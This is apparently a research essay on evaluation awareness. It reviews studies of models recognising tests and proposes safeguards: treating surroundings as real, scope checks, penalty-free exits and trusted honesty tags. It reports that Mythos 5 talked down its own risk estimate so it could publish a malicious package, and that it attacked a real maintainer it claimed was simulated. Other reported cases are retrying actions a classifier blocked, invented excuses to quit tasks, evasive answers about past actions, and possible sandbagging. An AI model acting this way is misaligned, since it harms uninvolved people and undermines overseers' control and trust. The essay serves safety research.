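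Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including many from tests that developers now run before release. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so today's strongest models can probably do better. But the models relied on some poor clues. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, although an assistant's writing style doesn't show whether its user is real.

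An agent with even the best of these scores could still make many mistakes. Suppose a hypothetical agent recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real jobs for tests. If 50 of its next 1,000 jobs are tests, it will identify 45 of them but also mistake 95 real jobs for tests, so about two-thirds of the jobs it labels as tests will be real.

The scores also measure what models can do when asked. In UK AISI's simulated security exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it mentioned alignment testing in 45% of answers.

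A model can recognise that it is in a test without knowing whether its actions have real effects. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models knew they were in a test but were wrong about what it was connected to. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measure awareness of simulation separately from awareness of being tested. In their exercises, most models considered in a majority of runs whether services such as GitHub were simulated, and they often treated the services as real in one passage and fake in another passage of the same run.

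It is also unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found signs that a model suspected a test in 19% of hazardous single-turn episodes and 6% of hazardous episodes where it acted step by step with feedback. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or an obvious hazard may have made it both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model wrote that the correct behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse, but it guessed that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

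Other research is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers artificially changed models' awareness of being in a test. The size and direction of the effect on behaviour varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model behaves much the same whether or not it says it is in a test. A model may also notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector could use internal activations to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7.

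### Telling a model that the simulation was real

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what models say when told that a simulation had real consequences. Eight models planned and carried out crimes such as theft and kidnapping in a text-based world with guards and police, which their instructions described as a simulation. In about one run in seven, the model used more force or destruction than its task required.

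Afterwards, the researchers showed each model the record of its own run and asked three multiple-choice questions: whether it had produced three listed actions, who had decided on them, and whether it was credible that a user had carried out the plan in real life. In some versions, they asserted that a user had done so, and in some they added that investigators had complete records and evidence. In some, they also said that responsibility depended on whether the user or the model had formed the plan. The table shows how often models called the claim credible when it came with supposed evidence.

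| Model | Claim with evidence | The same, with responsibility at stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.0% | 7.5% |
| Doubao-1.6 | 46.9% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At or near 0% | At or near 0% |

Nobody had carried out the plans, so the models in the bottom row were right, but they had no way to check. A model that dismissed every such claim would also dismiss a true warning. The three models in the middle are more worrying because a statement about who would be responsible for a crime made them less likely to believe that the crime had taken place, even though the statement is no evidence about whether it had.

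The two Claude models also changed their answers about what they had done, or stopped giving any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged all three listed actions in 87.5% of runs without any added claim, but in 6.2% when the questions included the supposed evidence and the statement about responsibility. Between those two conditions, the share of runs in which it declined to answer or gave no valid answer rose from 4.5% to 73.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer in 91.8% of runs without any claim, and in every run once the researchers said the events were real. The other six models acknowledged their actions in 88% to 100% of runs, whatever the researchers told them.

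Tang and colleagues call these missing answers refusals, but the models only declined to answer a question after the crimes were over. No model had a chance to stop after hearing that the crimes were real. The results therefore concern how models talk about an event afterwards, and don't show how an agent would act if it heard the same claim halfway through.

### Weighing the harm by the odds

An agent that can't be sure whether a target is real could weigh the possible harm by its probability. If *B* is the benefit of an action, *p* the probability that the target is real and *H* the harm if it is, the agent should proceed only when

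$$B > p \times H$$

Anthropic published an exchange that shows what can go wrong when a model acts without knowing whether its surroundings are real. Mythos 5 was about to register an account on PyPI, the public software registry, to publish its malicious package. In a replay, researchers interrupted it and asked for the probability that its target was real third-party infrastructure. It answered 5%, citing a security certificate it thought was fake and a clock it thought was simulated.

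Suppose, using invented figures, that finishing the exercise is worth 10 and attacking a real registry does 1,000 in harm. With a 5% chance that the registry is real, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, which is five times the benefit, so Mythos 5 should have stopped.

The researchers then pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. Mythos 5 dismissed its first answer as a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less". At 2%, the expected harm is 20, so under the rule it should still stop. At 1%, the expected harm equals the benefit of 10, and at anything lower it should proceed. The model had received no new information about the registry between the two answers. In its reasoning at that step of the original run, it had even remarked that the registry's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet".

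The arithmetic is sound, but the agent supplies the probability itself and can adjust both that and its estimate of the harm to justify finishing the task. Mythos 5 added that registering a throwaway account wasn't itself the harmful act. That was true, but the account's only purpose was to publish the package. An agent that weighs each step separately can carry out a plan it would have rejected at the start.

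Another source, such as a fresh copy of the model with no task to finish, could supply the estimate. That would probably help, since separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised far more of the evidence as real than the copy doing the exercise did. But if the possible harm were a million instead of a thousand, the agent would have to stop at any probability above 0.001%, and no model or person can estimate probabilities that finely. The rule also treats the benefit and the harm as if they fell on the same people. A security firm gains from finishing its test quickly, while the people asleep in the building bear the risk without having been asked whether 1% is acceptable.

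### Treating the surroundings as real

People who handle guns learn to treat every gun as loaded, whether or not they believe it is, even if they have just unloaded it. The rule exists because people have shot one another with guns they were sure were empty, and it works only if everyone follows it even when they feel sure.

An agent could follow a similar rule and do only what would be acceptable if everything it touched were real. Under OpenAI's rule about side effects, an agent should already do this unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. With such a rule, it wouldn't matter whether Mythos 5 estimated the probability at 5% or 1%.

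The rule would at least remove a common excuse. Anthropic examined the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in a simulated security exercise, and found none in which it wrote that both the infrastructure and the people were real. In 76% of the runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. Removing the excuse might not remove the behaviour, though. When researchers gave Mythos 5 stronger signs that a target was real, it changed what it wrote much more than what it did.

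Developers would therefore have to train models to follow the rule, not just state it. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. It is also concerned that models may then decide that aggressive actions are acceptable because the situation is simulated. A developer could discourage that inference by penalising reckless behaviour even in training tasks where everything is fake.

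An agent that treats the replica of the building's control system as real can still be useful to the security firm in an honest exercise. Security testers attack real systems all the time with the owner's permission, so the agent can open every door that its task covers. It would hold back mainly from things that no owner would allow on a live system, such as wiping the controller to see whether the backup works. An operator who has built a replica for that purpose can explicitly permit the wipe.

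A cautious agent would still be somewhat less useful, because it asks more questions and takes longer. Anthropic's staff preferred the version of Mythos 5 whose training had penalised unnecessary questions. The extra questions and time are reasonable for security work but probably excessive for an agent that tidies a spreadsheet, where treating the data as real may only require keeping a copy.

### Asking whose system it is

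An agent can also check whether its task covers a target, often without knowing whether the target is real. For Opus 4.7, this question mattered more than whether the target was real. When Anthropic's researchers asked it what the target system was, it gave an average probability of 47% that the system belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. On the invented figures above, a 25% chance of attacking an unconnected company gives an expected harm of 250 against a benefit of 10. Yet Opus 4.7 carried on in most replays until it saw that it had no permission.

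The wording of a question about authorisation can change an agent's answer. In one exchange, Opus 4.7 said it was 95% likely to be authorised, reasoning that taking part in an exercise with a set target was enough. It abandoned this position when the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether that covered a real company's live system. An agent should therefore have to name the person who gave permission and the system it covers. A boundary for play or practice works only if everyone who will be treated differently because of it accepts it, so permission should come from the system's owner or someone acting for the owner.

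The scope should also list what the agent may touch and forbid everything else. No organiser could list every stranger on the internet as a forbidden target, yet in a few of its answers to UK AISI, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer it had attacked must be simulated because his account wasn't on the forbidden list. Even a clear prohibition leaves room for argument. In Anthropic's tests for biased reasoning, one excuse was that publishing a package to a registry isn't really attacking the registry.

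Ordinary software can't be persuaded this way. It can check each command's destination against the list and block anything that isn't on it, which also avoids relying on a reminder that weakens within a few turns. The block still has to be strong. In a small number of experiments with a classifier that denied its actions, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Its workarounds were fairly simple, but a more capable agent might find better ones.

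A list of permitted targets can be wrong, because a person has to write it. If the engineer at the security firm typed the wrong address into the task, the real building is on the list and will pass both the agent's check and the software's. An agent that treated the surroundings as real, and so considered that people could be asleep behind those doors, might notice that the controller's name didn't match the client's, or might open one door and wait for confirmation before opening the other sixty.

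### A way to stop

Rules about real targets are hardest to keep when breaking them seems to be the only way to finish the exercise. When Anthropic's internal research model could end a broken exercise without penalty by giving a valid reason, it always ended it within four turns of losing its target.

The offer worked less well later in the run. In replays from the point where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. By then it had found something else to try. This result comes from one model and one kind of fault, but it suggests that an agent should know about the exit from the start and get a reminder as soon as something breaks.

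An exit without a penalty might also lead a model to quit whenever a task is difficult. In Mythos 5's training, 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved a made-up excuse to give up, such as calling a task infeasible, reconsidering, and then declaring it impossible. Early, weak evidence also suggested that exercises rewarding a model for accepting failure made it lazier, though Anthropic no longer thinks those exercises were a particular cause.

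Requiring the agent to give a reason is a good answer to this, because a person or another model can check afterwards whether the target had really disappeared. Giving up on a solvable exercise also does much less harm than being unable to give up on an impossible one. The first means someone has to run the exercise again, while the second may lead the agent to spend hours looking for a solution in other people's systems.

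### A label that an agent could trust

All of these rules make an agent more careful than necessary when the target really is a replica. A developer could avoid this if it could tell the agent "this is a test" in a way the agent had good reason to believe. At present the agent gets only a sentence in its instructions, and anyone who can write those instructions can include that sentence even when it is false.

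Lukas Finnveden has proposed something similar for another purpose: letting developers make believable offers to AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes an "honesty string", a sequence of characters that a developer would show its models only when telling them the truth. The developer would announce the policy publicly, so that models learned about it in training, and filter the string out of everything users send. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into a pair of tags placed around a statement. Only designated administrators could use the tags, the company would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the log each quarter.

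The same tags could surround a statement such as "the door controller at this address is a replica". The agent could then wipe the controller to test the backup, and a thief who typed the same words without the tags would gain nothing.

Someone will try to forge the tags. Forethought's draft proposes filtering them, and strings that look nearly the same, out of users' messages and the results of internal tools. It also proposes training models to tell the real tags from close imitations. Redwood Research knows of no scheme that would let a language model check a cryptographic key by itself, though a key seems a more natural solution. The model would have to rely on an outside tool, and protecting that tool from tampering may be no easier than filtering the tags. Neither method gives much protection to a model that people can download, since whoever runs it also controls the filter. Forethought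 would train such a model to understand how weak the protection is, which in practice means giving the tags little weight.

### Tests that have to look real

If every exercise carries a trustworthy label, testers will learn how agents behave in labelled exercises but very little about what they do in real work. The same problem exists even without labels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

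Developers could label only tests of skill, such as whether an agent can break into a machine, and leave tests of conduct unlabelled. The division is imperfect because, as Li and colleagues point out, a model that knows someone is measuring its skill may deliberately do badly. Developers would also have to avoid labelling real work as real. If every genuine job came with a trusted statement that it was genuine, the absence of that statement would reveal every test. Forethought similarly wants its tags to be rare so that models don't take their absence as a sign of deception.

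If an agent treats its surroundings as real and behaves the same way whether or not it thinks a target is real, it matters much less that it has recognised a test. Testers can check for this by repeating an exercise with stronger or weaker signs that the target is real and comparing what the agent does. An agent that stays within its scope only when the exercise looks like a test has not learned the rule that it should stay within scope.

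The objection I find hardest to answer is about error, not forgery.

Anthropic's staff believed that the models in its security tests had no internet access, so they could have said so between honesty tags without breaking Forethought's policy, which forbids only intentional deception. The models would then have had even more reason to dismiss the signs that they were online. A label should therefore contain something that someone has checked, for example that the test machine could not reach any outside address at nine o'clock. It should never add targets to the agent's scope. If the agent reaches an outside address at ten, it should treat the label as out of date, stop, and tell the people running the test.
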